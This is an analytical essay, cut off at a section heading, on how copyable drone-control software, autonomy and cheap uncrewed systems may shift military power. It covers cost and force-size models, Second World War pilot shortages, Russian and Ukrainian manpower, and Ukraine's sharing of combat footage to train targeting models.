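# Machines that can be copied, and that outrun and outlast soldiers: how they change military power

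## The claim and the terms it uses

An uncrewed system is a military machine with nobody aboard, such as a drone, a boat or a ground robot. A person may steer it from a distance, or software may do some or all of the steering. Armed forces have used such machines since the Second World War, and for most of that time nearly every one needed a trained person at the controls. Software now does part of that person's work. Unlike a trained person, software can be copied, and that difference matters in war.

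When a fighter pilot dies in a crash, the air force loses the aircraft and the years of training and flying that made the pilot useful. Colleagues can teach a recruit some of what the pilot knew, but the recruit still has to spend years training and flying. When an uncrewed aircraft crashes, the developer still has the software that flew it and can install the same version, or a corrected one, on the next aircraft.

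For example, on April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after takeoff. It was one of several prototypes of an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. Chip.pl's *Rozbił się “Dark Merlin”* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt and that test flights stopped until further notice. The company's president later blamed a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. By December the type was flying again, and Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, described one launching an air-to-air missile at a simulated target. The programme had lost one aircraft and some months. But a flaw in an autopilot's design is presumably present in every aircraft that uses the autopilot, whereas a pilot's bad habit is limited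 to that pilot. A shared fault is a weakness like this one, present in every copy of the same software, so that all copies can fail at once.

The claim based on this difference is that military power will move towards whoever can build machines in quantity, power them and run capable software, and away from whoever merely has many people to put in uniform. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, makes a related but narrower case in *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview. He thinks the spread of cheap, accurate weapons can "transform the military balance of power", and that this spread has not required the most advanced AI. The argument from copying goes further than his because it depends on software that can do much of a soldier's job.

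### Capability, platforms and losses

Military capability is what a force can do against a particular opponent, such as hold a town, sink a ship or keep aircraft out of an area. It depends on training, supply and organisation as well as weapons and numbers, so a count of tanks or drones measures it badly. The balance of power is the distribution of military capability among states or groups, and it determines what each can force on the others or deny them.

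Every uncrewed system has a platform, the physical machine, and many also have control software, the trained program that perceives, decides and steers. A platform is attritable if it is cheap enough that its owner can accept losing it in use. An uncrewed platform is not necessarily attritable. American crews fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone, by remote control, so they survive when one is lost, but the fleet still shrinks. Turan (2026), in *US military loses roughly 25% of Reaper drone fleet in Iran war*, cites the Washington Post for losses of 45 or more aircraft worth $30 million to $50 million each. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* gives a lower price of about $16 million, which the manufacturer confirmed, and quotes a retired general, Houston Cantwell, who says that no plan exists to replace the aircraft.

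Analysts often judge such losses by the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends to attack or defend, divided by what the other side spends or loses in the same exchange. Horowitz says in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that in the Red Sea the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at Houthi drones that cost $20,000 to $50,000. Each missile cost 40 to 100 times as much as the drone it was fired at. The ratio leaves out the value of the ship that the missile saved, so firing can be sensible even when the ratio is very unfavorable. An unfavorable ratio becomes a problem when the exchange repeats until the money or the missiles run out.

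### Who selects the target

People use "autonomous" loosely, and the differences between its meanings affect how far a force can grow. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a remotely operated platform as one actively controlled by an operator who is not aboard. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Its autonomy is supervised if a person watches and can stop it, and full if nobody is in a position to step in.

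A semi-autonomous weapon falls between remote control and autonomy. It may track and prioritise targets and home in on them by itself, but it may engage only what an operator has selected. The operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Academic writers tend to use "in the loop" for the human's role in roughly this arrangement and "on the loop" for the human's role in supervised autonomy.

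Which label fits a weapon depends on the rules for its use as well as its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final call on each engagement. A change of rules could turn the same machine from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The capability is not entirely new. The Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks enemy radars, arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s.

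American policy is looser than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the current 2023 directive, pointed out that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.

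If one operator can handle *k* machines, a force of *N* machines needs *N/k* operators. Under remote control, *k* is about one, or less than one for an aircraft that stays up long enough to need a second shift. A state that doubles its remotely controlled drones must therefore roughly double its trained operators, although it no longer risks their lives. Autonomy raises *k*. It also removes the dependence on a communications link, which Turan reports was lost before an unspecified number of the lost Reapers crashed. Horowitz expects jamming to push armed forces towards more autonomy for this reason.

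Current practice is well short of the limit. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reports a test in which a crewed F-22 controlled a single uncrewed jet, Anduril's rival to the General Atomics aircraft. Even fully autonomous machines would need people to maintain, arm, transport and command them.

### Copying software and building hardware

Replicability means how cheaply and quickly a force can add one more fighting unit of the same quality. For an uncrewed system the answer comes in two very different parts. Suppose that developing the control software costs *D*, that each platform costs *h* to build, and that loading the software onto one more platform costs *s*. Then *n* units cost

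*D + n(h + s)*,

and the average unit costs *D/n + h + s*. Since *s* is close to zero, the software's share of the price shrinks as the force grows, and the platform's share stays. With invented figures of $1 billion for development and $50,000 for each platform, a thousand units cost about $1.05 million apiece and a million units cost about $51,000 apiece. (Factories also get cheaper with practice, which this leaves out.) Human training has some fixed costs too, such as schools and manuals, but every additional soldier needs additional months of instruction.

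So the software's cost matters most for a small force and the platform's cost for a large one. An army can't be copied for free even if its software can, because each copy of the software needs a platform to run on. That platform must have sensors and an onboard computer that the program can use. The software and the platform can come from different suppliers. Chip.pl reports that the YFQ-42A flew a semi-autonomous mission in February 2026 using autonomy software from a company other than the aircraft's maker.

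Institutions add a delay that the formula omits. The Department of Defense requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. If a weapon originally needed senior approval, a substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets can trigger a new senior review before development and another before fielding. A much-improved program may therefore be slow to get approved, even though copying an approved one is fast.

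### From mass to precision and back

The remote-controlled machines of the Second World War lacked this replicable skill. Germany's Goliath was a small tracked vehicle packed with explosive, which a soldier steered to its target through a trailing cable. A crew in another tank steered each Soviet teletank by radio. Each extra machine needed an extra controller, and neither weapon changed the general rule that the bigger force had better odds.

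Soldiers call that advantage mass. A Hoover Institution essay gives the American military definition, "the concentration of the effects of combat power at the decisive place and time", which covers where a commander sends the force as well as how large it is. In the late 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union had more troops and tanks in Europe, and the United States tried to do without superior numbers. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) recounts how the Americans planned to find Soviet forces far behind the front and hit them accurately before they could join the battle. Soviet generals saw the Americans pulling ahead and named the combination of sensors, networks and long-range weapons the "reconnaissance-strike complex", according to Joshi's *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield*.

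Accuracy can substitute for numbers because it reduces the shots needed per hit. Bombs with a 2% chance of hitting take fifty drops per hit on average, while those with an 80% chance take fewer than two. Horowitz and Schwartz note that under a fifth of bombs in the Second World War landed within 1,000 feet of their targets. By 1991, guided bombs were doing a disproportionate share of the damage in the American-led war against Iraq. But precision strike was expensive because it required satellites, aircraft, submarines and missiles that worked together, and highly trained people to run them. The United States deliberately accepted a smaller force in exchange for this capability, which almost no other country could match for roughly two decades after the mid-1990s.

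Then the components became cheap. Horowitz credits AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and the spread of guidance technology that is now about fifty years old. He coined the term "precise mass" for the large numbers of cheap, accurate uncrewed systems that resulted. Ukraine, a fairly poor country, can build drones by the million, and the Houthis can threaten shipping. Horowitz and Schwartz recommend a mixture of cheap and expensive weapons, because a submarine or stealthy aircraft that the enemy cannot locate is safe from any number of cheap drones.

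The Pentagon's leadership has come to a similar view. "Today we need both quality and quantity," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech on September 30, 2026, covered by The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Despite that headline, the new Autonomous Warfare Command is still a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and officials have until October 1, 2027 to establish a pathway to it.

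### The argument in five premises

Precise mass is a description of what has happened. The larger claim about military power is a forecast, and it rests on a chain of premises:

1. The owner of a trained machine can copy its skill to other machines.
2. Factories can build bodies faster than societies can raise and train people.
3. Machines exceed some human limits, including limits on speed and endurance.
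4. The size of a force therefore comes to depend on factories, energy and computing power more than on population.
5. Military power therefore moves towards whoever has these.

The ability to copy a machine's software is very little evidence that its skill can be copied too. A proper test would load the software onto a second machine of the same type, then onto a different type, and measure how much of the performance carries over. The test would also need an enemy who changes tactics, since the Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. If engineers must retrain the software for each new type of machine and each new front, the premise that these machines can be copied is true only in a weak sense.

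The relevant evidence for comparing building machines with training soldiers is how long each takes to replace under wartime losses, which will differ by type of machine. Horowitz and Schwartz contrast attritable drones, which factories can produce relatively quickly, with attack submarines, which take far longer. The Reaper has no replacement plan, which fits poorly with the premise, but this may reflect a choice about what to buy rather than a limit on what industry could make.

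Human limits are the easiest to measure, with clocks and accelerometers, and also the easiest to over-interpret. According to Task & Purpose, a Reaper can stay airborne for more than 24 hours, which no pilot could do alone. But it flies slowly and often low, and Iran shot many down. Evidence for the claim therefore has to show that a machine's advantage changed the result of a fight.

The premise about force size can be tested. If it is right, countries with small populations and strong industries should field disproportionately large forces for their populations, and armies with many machines should need fewer soldiers for the same task. If armies with millions of drones keep conscripting at the old rate, the machines are adding to manpower without replacing it. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) takes roughly this second view, arguing that Western faith in uncrewed systems over human mass reflects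 cultural bias more than the demands of present-day war.

The last premise is the hardest to test, because victory in war has many causes. One approach is to model how numbers translate into fighting strength. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* applies two attrition models to drones. In the Lanchester square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. In Wayne Hughes's salvo model, weapons arrive in bursts that the defender can partly intercept. Such models can indicate which side should win an exchange of fire, but checking them requires knowing which side actually took ground, deterred an attack or forced a concession.

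Even then, factories and computers may be the wrong measure of military power. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Horowitz stresses organisational capital, an armed force's ability to change how it works in time to use a new technology. Prussia beat France in 1870 by making better use of the railway, the rifle and the telegraph, none of which it had invented. Horowitz also argues that being first helps most when a weapon is expensive and purely military, as stealth was. Drones built from commercial parts are cheap and not purely military, so power might spread to many actors at once, including weak ones. *Ghost in the Machine* predicts that wars between machines will be easier to start and harder to finish. If so, the side with the larger output could win most of the exchanges and still not get the settlement it fought for.

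## What a soldier costs and how slowly one is replaced

To judge the premise that factories can build machine bodies faster than societies can raise and train people, we first need figures for what a soldier costs and how long one takes to replace. Money and time are separate problems, because a rich state may easily afford a soldier it can't replace before the battle is over.

### What one soldier costs

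The spending starts with recruitment. Fortune (2025) reported that American forces spent more than $6 billion over three years on recruiting and retaining people. The US Army also runs a course of up to 90 days to bring weaker applicants up to its academic or fitness standards before basic training. Army recruiting is currently going well, with more than 61,500 recruits signed for fiscal 2026 with four months of the year left, according to U.S. Army's *US Army meets FY26 recruiting goals* (2026).

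An American infantry recruit trains for about 22 weeks, according to Air Force Times (2026). HonestMOS, a website about Army jobs, estimates the cost at $47,000 per recruit, but that figure is unofficial and is only a rough guide.

A fighter pilot costs more than a hundred times as much to train. Sandboxx's *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* reproduces figures that RAND, a research organisation, worked out with the US Air Force in 2019. In 2018 dollars, training one pilot cost $5.6 million for the F-16, $10.2 million for the F-35A and $10.9 million for the F-22. The figures cover training from the first flight screening to the unit that teaches the particular aircraft, and include the student's pay and the running costs of the training fleet. Those running costs explain much of the spread, since a pilot for the C-17 cargo plane cost only $1.1 million. Aviation A2Z (2026)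 adjusts RAND's figures for inflation to give a range of $7 million to nearly $17 million, and the training still takes several years. According to Breaking Defense, RAND concluded that the Air Force saves money by paying experienced pilots large bonuses to stay.

Pay and benefits come on top. CBO's *Military Compensation* (2023), from the US Congressional Budget Office, splits the yearly cost of two typical service members in 2023 like this:

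| | Median enlisted member (average age 22) | Median officer (average age 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay and allowances, with their tax advantage | $67,100 | $119,800 |
| Health care and other current benefits | $19,800 | $19,800 |
| Pension and health care in retirement | $23,500 | $40,900 |
| Total | $110,400 | $180,500 |

By these figures, training an infantry soldier costs about as much as five months of the median enlisted member's compensation. Training an F-16 pilot costs $6.8 million in 2023 dollars, as much as 38 years of the median officer's compensation. So replacing an infantry soldier with a machine would mostly save pay and benefits, while replacing a fighter pilot would mostly save training, which is the cost that copying software reduces.

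The table omits what the Department of Veterans Affairs spends on disability payments, medical care and compensation for the survivors of the dead. That department's share came to $321 billion in the 2024 budget request, compared with $230 billion for compensation in the Department of Defense's budget. Much of the money goes to people who served decades ago, so dividing it by the size of today's force would not give a cost per soldier. But a state that recruits people today takes on similar costs for the future. Compensation per service member has also grown. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) cites an estimate that it cost 4.1 times as much in real terms in the 2026 budget as in 1970.

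The owner of an uncrewed platform pays no crew pensions, and no compensation to families when it crashes. Over forty years, those savings could exceed the purchase price. They matter much less in a war that lasts two or three years, because most of the payments would fall due after the war, and until then the army is limited by how fast trained people arrive.

### How recruits and losses set the size of a force

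Suppose a force has *N* members and gains *r* trained replacements a month. Each month it loses a share *λ* of its members to death, wounds, capture, desertion or discharge. Next month's force is then

*N + r − λN*.

The force stops changing when gains equal losses, which means *r = λN*, and so

*N = r/λ*.

A hypothetical army that trains 5,000 recruits and loses 5% of its members each month can sustain 100,000 soldiers. If the loss rate doubles to 10%, the same recruitment sustains only 50,000. The army's starting size makes no difference in the long run. With the same recruitment and a 5% loss rate, an army of 300,000 would shrink towards 100,000, closing half the remaining gap every 13 or 14 months. The same formula works for platforms, with factory output as *r*.

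The length of training does not appear in the formula because, in a steady state, a longer course only raises the number of people in training at any time. With 5,000 recruits a month and a five-month course, the army has 25,000 trainees to feed and teach, but 5,000 still graduate each month.

The training delay slows an army's recovery from sudden heavy losses. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the army of 100,000 loses 40,000 in one month, and the government immediately doubles recruiting to 10,000 a month. People already in training keep arriving at the old rate, and the monthly loss rate returns to 5%. If recruits needed no training, the army would pass 100,000 again in the seventh month. With a five-month course, it would do so in the eleventh. With a two-year course, it would take until the 27th, because none of the additional recruits would reach the front in the first 24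 months.

Commanders in that position are tempted to shorten the course. A shorter course delivers people sooner, but badly trained people die faster, which raises the loss rate *λ*. If *λ* rises by more than the supply of graduates does, the force ends up smaller.

### When pilots ran short

Japan and Germany both went through this in the Second World War. *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025) describes what happened, but its publisher, the Mitchell Institute, is an air-power think tank that wants the United States to have more pilots, so it has a stake in the lesson readers draw.

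Japan entered the war with an elite corps of naval pilots. Their training lasted 3.25 years and eliminated 70% of candidates, compared with about 40% in the US Army Air Forces. The navy kept its best pilots in action instead of rotating them home, and it lost many of them. It began large-scale training reforms only in 1943, after the losses at Midway and Guadalcanal. Even an immediate response would have been too slow under the old system, because a cadet who started the full course in July 1942, the month after Midway, would have finished in October 1945, after Japan had surrendered.

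By 1944 Japan had cut pilot training to between two and six months, and fuel shortages reduced the flying time within it. Commanders ordered the new graduates not to attempt carrier landings. In the battle off the Marianas in June 1944, Japan lost 366 aircraft in the air and the US Navy lost 30. American radar and newer fighters also contributed to that result. The Mitchell Institute thinks Japan's aircraft industry was also too small to replace its losses, so Japan is not a clear example of a force with enough good aircraft but too few pilots.

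In September 1939 the pilots of the Luftwaffe, the German air force, averaged about 240 flying hours, somewhat more than their British opponents. *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness* (Davie, 2021) describes how the Luftwaffe then repeatedly drew on its flying schools, sending instructors into combat and using the schools' transport aircraft to supply surrounded troops. Germany still raised the number of aircrew trained from 5,299 in 1942 to 12,164 in 1943, but only by giving each fewer hours. By the start of 1944 new fighter pilots joined their units with about 160 hours, less than half of what British and American pilots had, according to the hobby site WW2 Weapons.

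From May 1940 to December 1942 the Luftwaffe lost on average 65% of its fighter strength every six months. In the first half of 1944 it lost 250%, which is possible only if new fighters keep arriving, so the factories were evidently still delivering. The loss rate (*λ*) had nearly quadrupled while the output of aircrew (*r*) had grown 2.3 times, so by *N = r/λ* the sustainable force would shrink by about 40%. This estimate is very rough, because the training figures include bomber crews and a pilot can survive the loss of a fighter. Poor training was also not the only reason that *λ* rose, since the American P-51 outperformed most of what the Germans flew.

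Training people is not always the bottleneck, as the United States showed in the Second World War. In 1937 the Army Air Corps graduated 184 pilots from advanced training. By the end of the war the Army Air Forces had produced more than 250,000, largely by hiring civilian flying schools. They shortened the course only from nine months to seven and kept flight instruction at 140 hours. WW2 Weapons puts American pilots above 320 hours, so the 140 must be a narrower count. The Army Air Forces trained enough pilots that experienced ones could go home and teach. An industrial country with spare training capacity can therefore produce skilled people in enormous numbers, provided that it starts before the losses do.

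A second delay follows graduation, because new pilots gain experience by flying with experienced ones. A squadron can therefore turn only a limited number of new pilots into experienced ones each year, a limit that a RAND dissertation on the US Air Force calls its absorption capacity. Sending the squadron more graduates than that does not give it more experienced pilots. Even without wartime losses, the US Air Force was nearly 1,850 pilots short in 2024, and more than half of those missing were fighter pilots.

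### Manpower in Russia and Ukraine

Since an unpopular mobilisation in September 2022, Russia has relied mostly on volunteers, who receive a signing bonus from the Defence Ministry, another from their region, high wages, and the promise of generous payments to their families if they die, according to RFE/RL's *Why Are Russian Regions Cutting Signing Bonuses For Soldiers Heading To Ukraine?*. Antena 3's *Recrutările în armata lui Putin scad cu 11%* reports that the average bonus offered in the regions has reached 2.4 million roubles (about €27,000), about 20% more than a year earlier. Even so, 34,000 people signed up in October 2026, 11% fewer than in October 2025. At the average rate, bonuses for October's recruits would total roughly €900 million.

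Russia's regions are struggling to pay. Mordovia raised its bonus to 3 million roubles on August 18 but cut it to 800,000 by September 15, according to The Insider's *Russian regions are cutting back on bonus payments for contract soldiers*. Irkutsk also cut its bonus, but now pays middlemen 1.5 million roubles for each foreigner they recruit. At least ten regions have also reduced payments to the families of dead soldiers, according to Antena 3.

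The contract figures come from Janis Kluge, an economist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who infers them from the bonuses that appear in public budgets. They look fairly reliable, because regional and federal budgets give similar totals. For the first quarter of 2026, Kluge's *Russian recruitment fell by 20% in Q1/2026* puts the number of recruits at 70,500 using regional budgets, and his later *Federal budget data shows 71,216 new contract soldiers in Q1 2026* uses federal ones. Russian officials claim more. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, announced 127,000 for January to April, while the regional data suggested about 100,000.

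Losses are harder to establish. Infobae's *Rusia pierde más tropas de las que recluta* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted more than 54,000 Russian dead and wounded in October 2026, the highest monthly figure of the war, and that Ukraine's Delta system visually confirmed more than 41,000. Western intelligence services put the current rate at about 50,000 a month. Vladimir Putin says Russia has about 700,000 men fighting in Ukraine, according to América TeVé's *Ucrania enfrenta escasez de tropas en el frente*.

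With the General Staff's count, *λ* is 54,000/700,000, or 7.7% a month, and 34,000 recruits a month would eventually sustain an army of about 440,000. With the confirmed count, they would sustain about 580,000. At the General Staff's higher loss rate, the army would be halfway to its new size in about nine months.

But this treats every wounded man as gone for good. By Ukrainian statistics, 60% to 70% of Russian casualties are deaths. If all of the wounded returned to duty, October's permanent losses would be between 32,000 and 38,000, about the same as the intake. Whether the Russian army is shrinking therefore depends heavily on how many wounded men return, and on whether October was typical. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War believe that recruiting has fallen short of losses for several months. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment warns that Russian forces will start to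 run down unless recruiting picks up or the state mobilises people. Because the state can choose to mobilise, *r* is partly a political choice.

Ukraine conscripts men, and it too is short of soldiers. Some frontline units are at half strength despite the country's advances with drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026). Ukraine has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, including wounded veterans and others who can't serve, and its armed forces have about 1 million people. In March 2026 the defence minister at the time said that about 2 million men were evading service and about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission, figures repeated in the National Herald's *Ukraine grapples with troop shortage as war enters 5th year*. Employers had obtained deferments for another 950,000 men by January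 2025.

Those absences add to *λ* in the formula. Prosecutors recorded 21,602 cases of desertion or absence in October 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's AWOL and military desertion crisis*. In a force of a million, that is 2.2% a month, not counting casualties. The actual loss is smaller, because some of these soldiers return and others leave only to get into a different unit. Still, part of *λ* depends on how commanders treat people. One soldier who left told the newspaper that his commanders kept ordering missions that got men killed needlessly, and that the army would have enough men if commanders valued them. The Ukrainian military analyst Taras Chmut similarly blames how the army manages and deploys its people more than how many it has.

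The shortage also makes itself worse. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, points out that units short of soldiers can't rotate them out, and that exhausted soldiers suffer more casualties. The pilots' losses spiralled in the same way, but because of poor training rather than fatigue.

Two armies that use drones on a huge scale are both desperately short of people, which counts against the idea that current machines replace soldiers one for one. But the drones also contribute to the shortage. Infobae links the high proportion of dead among Russian casualties to the number of drones over the battlefield, and Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces claim 14,545 Russian dead and wounded in the first 24 days of November. A machine can therefore shift military power by raising the enemy's *λ*, even if its owner needs as many soldiers as before.

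### Which jobs autonomy removes

An infantry soldier may dig a position, hold it overnight, repair a vehicle in the morning and spend the afternoon at a checkpoint, searching cars and mostly talking to frightened civilians. An attack drone does one of these jobs, sometimes much better. The deputy commander of a Ukrainian battalion near Pokrovsk told the Associated Press that he could barely hold his sector with the people and equipment he had, and that advancing would mean greater losses. Drones may open a gap in the Russian line, but people still have to occupy it.

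An essay from the Internet Governance Project argues that military technology expands the soldier's role rather than replacing the soldier. Its main evidence is that American soldiers carry about 45 kg in full combat gear, the same as Roman legionaries did. This proves little, because it suggests that armies load people to the limit of what they can carry but leaves open how many people an army needs.

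American fighter squadrons typically need 1.25 pilots per aircraft, or 30 pilots for 24 aircraft, so that some can rest, plan and supervise while others fly. Flying an aircraft remotely doesn't by itself reduce the number of people needed. A Reaper drone has a basic ground crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator, so a 24-hour flight in eight-hour shifts would take six people, not counting cover for days off.

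Suppose that one control station needs *o* operators across all shifts and handles *k* machines, and that each machine also needs *m* people to maintain, arm, move and guard it. The number of people per machine is then

*o/k + m*.

Autonomy in the air reduces only the first term, the number of operators per aircraft. With six operators and an invented *m* of ten, a remotely controlled aircraft needs 16 people. If one station can handle ten aircraft, the figure falls to 10.6, but more autonomy in the air cannot bring it below ten. Going lower requires a simpler machine or robots that do the maintenance. A drone that flies once and explodes needs hardly any maintenance, which may save more labour than autonomy does.

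Autonomy therefore eliminates the work of operating the controls, much of the work of watching video, and the training for both. People still do most of the logistics, and they still decide whether to attack wherever the rules reserve that decision for a person. Forces that buy many drones also have to reorganise their people. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) advise the Pentagon to change its training, personnel and organisation along with its equipment.

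The Mitchell Institute goes further and argues that uncrewed jets will not reduce the need for experienced fighter pilots, because software handles surprises badly. Engineers at the companies building the jets told the Institute, no later than January 2025, that AI able to replace a pilot was decades away. The point about surprises is fair, but the engineers' forecast is old for this field, and the Institute has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

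Even without autonomy, remote control can lower *λ*, because operators usually survive the loss of a drone. If 1% of operators left the force each month instead of 5%, the 5,000 monthly recruits in the invented example could sustain a force of 500,000 instead of 100,000. A real army would gain less, because operators burn out and the enemy hunts for them.

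## Copying a trained skill from one machine to many

The military value of copying control software depends on what the software can do and how long it keeps working against an enemy who adapts.

### From combat video to a working copy

The clearest military example is software that recognises targets in a drone's video. To build it, people pick out frames from footage and label what is in them, such as a truck half hidden under trees. A training program runs these frames through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers then test the model on frames they kept out of the training, because a model can do well on familiar pictures and badly on new ones.

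The finished model is a file, and copying it to another drone with the same camera and computer takes minutes. When the drones fly, their cameras record new scenes. People label some of those too, and the developers use them to retrain the model, then send the new file to the whole fleet.

Ukraine runs this cycle on a national scale through a platform called Avengers AI Labs. The platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, and they include images of tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed attack drones. About 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays New York Times reporting. After checking a model's accuracy, a company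 can build it into the controls of an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat.

At 30 frames a second, five million frames would make only about 46 hours of continuous video, whereas Ukraine has recorded millions of hours, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. Developers presumably choose frames far apart, so the collection is much more varied than 46 continuous hours would be. Labels are scarcer than footage. If one person spent 30 seconds labelling each frame, 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work.

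Test scores can also be ambiguous. The head of one company that trained a combat model on the platform claims a false-signal rate below 5%. That could mean that fewer than 5% of the model's alarms were false, or that it raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of frames with no target. In the second case, a drone that scans 10,000 empty frames could raise almost 500 false alarms. Most AI-equipped drones still need a person to confirm the target, although Fakti.bg says that Russia and Ukraine have both used a few fully autonomous attack drones.

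Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, gives figures for what a copied skill can add in combat. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he says elite Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones hit their targets up to 70% to 75% of the time, while average pilots manage perhaps 15% to 20%. Software that steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, and in some cases the last two kilometres, raises the hit rate above 80%, and the pilot needs only about 30 minutes of training. An average pilot would then use one or two drones per hit instead of five to seven.

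Joshi seems to have got the 80% figure from the organisations that build these systems, so it may be too high. If it is roughly right, a file gives an ordinary pilot the accuracy of an elite one. But the file handles only the last part of the attack, so somebody still has to find the target, fly most of the way to it and judge whether it is worth hitting.

The drone's own computer also limits what can be copied. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model of about 700 gigabytes, would fit on a fingernail-sized SD card, though running it is much harder. A drone could lift a powerful data-centre processor and a spare battery, but the article estimates that the battery would power the processor for only about 10 seconds. Most drones therefore leave heavy analysis to a computer on the ground and need a link to it. Without the link, a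 drone has to use a smaller model that can do less.

Moving the file to a different type of machine is even harder. A boat and a quadcopter respond differently to their controls, so steering software trained for one works badly on the other. Recognition software should transfer better, but a tank looks quite different from above than it does from the ground.

### The cost of *n* skilled machines

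If *F* is the cost of training the software, including the data, labelling, computing and tests, and *m* is the cost of the hardware and computing for one copy, the earlier formula for the cost of *n* units becomes

*C(n) = F + n·m*.

To compare this with human training, which an army pays for again with every person, leave out the aircraft or rifle that a person or a program would need. If a person costs *t* to train and the computer for one copy of the software costs *c*, software is cheaper when *F + n·c* is less than *n·t*, which means when

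*n > F/(t − c)*.

If the software costs $500 million to train and each computer costs $5,000, the software becomes cheaper than training American infantry recruits, at an unofficial estimate of $47,000 each, after about 11,900 copies. It becomes cheaper than training F-16 pilots, at $5.6 million each, after about 90 copies. Software that could fly a fighter in combat would surely cost more than $500 million, but even at $10 billion it would break even at about 1,800 copies. No current software does all of either job, but the comparison suggests that the financial incentive is strongest for skills that people learn slowly and expensively.

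For a drone that explodes on its target, *n* is the number of drones that ever carry the software, which can be far larger than the number in stock. An army that uses 100,000 drones a month and keeps the same software for three months spreads *F* over 300,000 drones. If *F* is $30 million, that is $100 per drone.

Three months may be optimistic, because the enemy changes camouflage, vehicles and jamming. If each retraining costs *U*, the total cost after *j* updates is *F + j·U + n·m*. The update cost, like *F*, doesn't grow with the fleet, so each drone's share of it falls as an army adds identical drones. An army with twenty small fleets of incompatible drones may have to pay for much of the work twenty times.

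### What a destroyed drone leaves behind

A destroyed drone can still help train the fleet if its data reached the ground first. A remotely controlled drone sends this data almost automatically, because the pilot needs live video to steer. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that programmers train their models on the same video. The recording usually stops before it shows how much damage the explosion did, so learning that requires a second drone watching from a distance.

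Autonomy weakens this arrangement. Suppose that jamming cuts the link a kilometre from the target and the software flies the rest. If the drone misses, the developers have no video of the only part of the flight that their software controlled. The missing video also comes from the places with the heaviest jamming, so a model retrained on the video that came back would improve mainly at the easier attacks. A fibre-optic cable trailing behind the drone solves the problem as long as the cable stays intact, and a reusable drone can bring its recordings back.

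If a fleet of drones makes 100,000 flights in a month and 20% of them return usable data, the developers gain 20,000 flights of experience, far more than any human pilot could make. They must label the useful parts and retrain the software before they can pass the improvement to every drone.

In 2026 Ukraine turned this stock of experience into something it could trade. In January Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a system on which allies could train software with Ukrainian data, and called the data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations. The platform that followed offers constantly updated collections, with images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*.

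Zavadska (2026) reported in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* that a separate dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage in June. One person would need 57 years to watch that much without a break. Enabled Intelligence will use the footage to train drone software, according to Hale (2026) in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

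Then in September Britain became the first foreign government to get access to Avengers AI Labs itself. Up to 12 British companies can train models there. The British defence ministry particularly wants drones that work with poor communications or without satellite navigation, Livingstone reports. Ukraine provides its existing footage free of charge, but the companies must license any software they develop with it to the Ukrainian army.

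*Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the companies work inside a protected system that the data never leaves. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay makes the data less useful, because some of the enemy's methods will have changed by the time a British engineer sees it. The footage shows mostly Russian equipment in Ukrainian fields and towns, so Britain would need other data for a war at sea or in the Arctic.

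### Cyber operations, where nobody has to build a body

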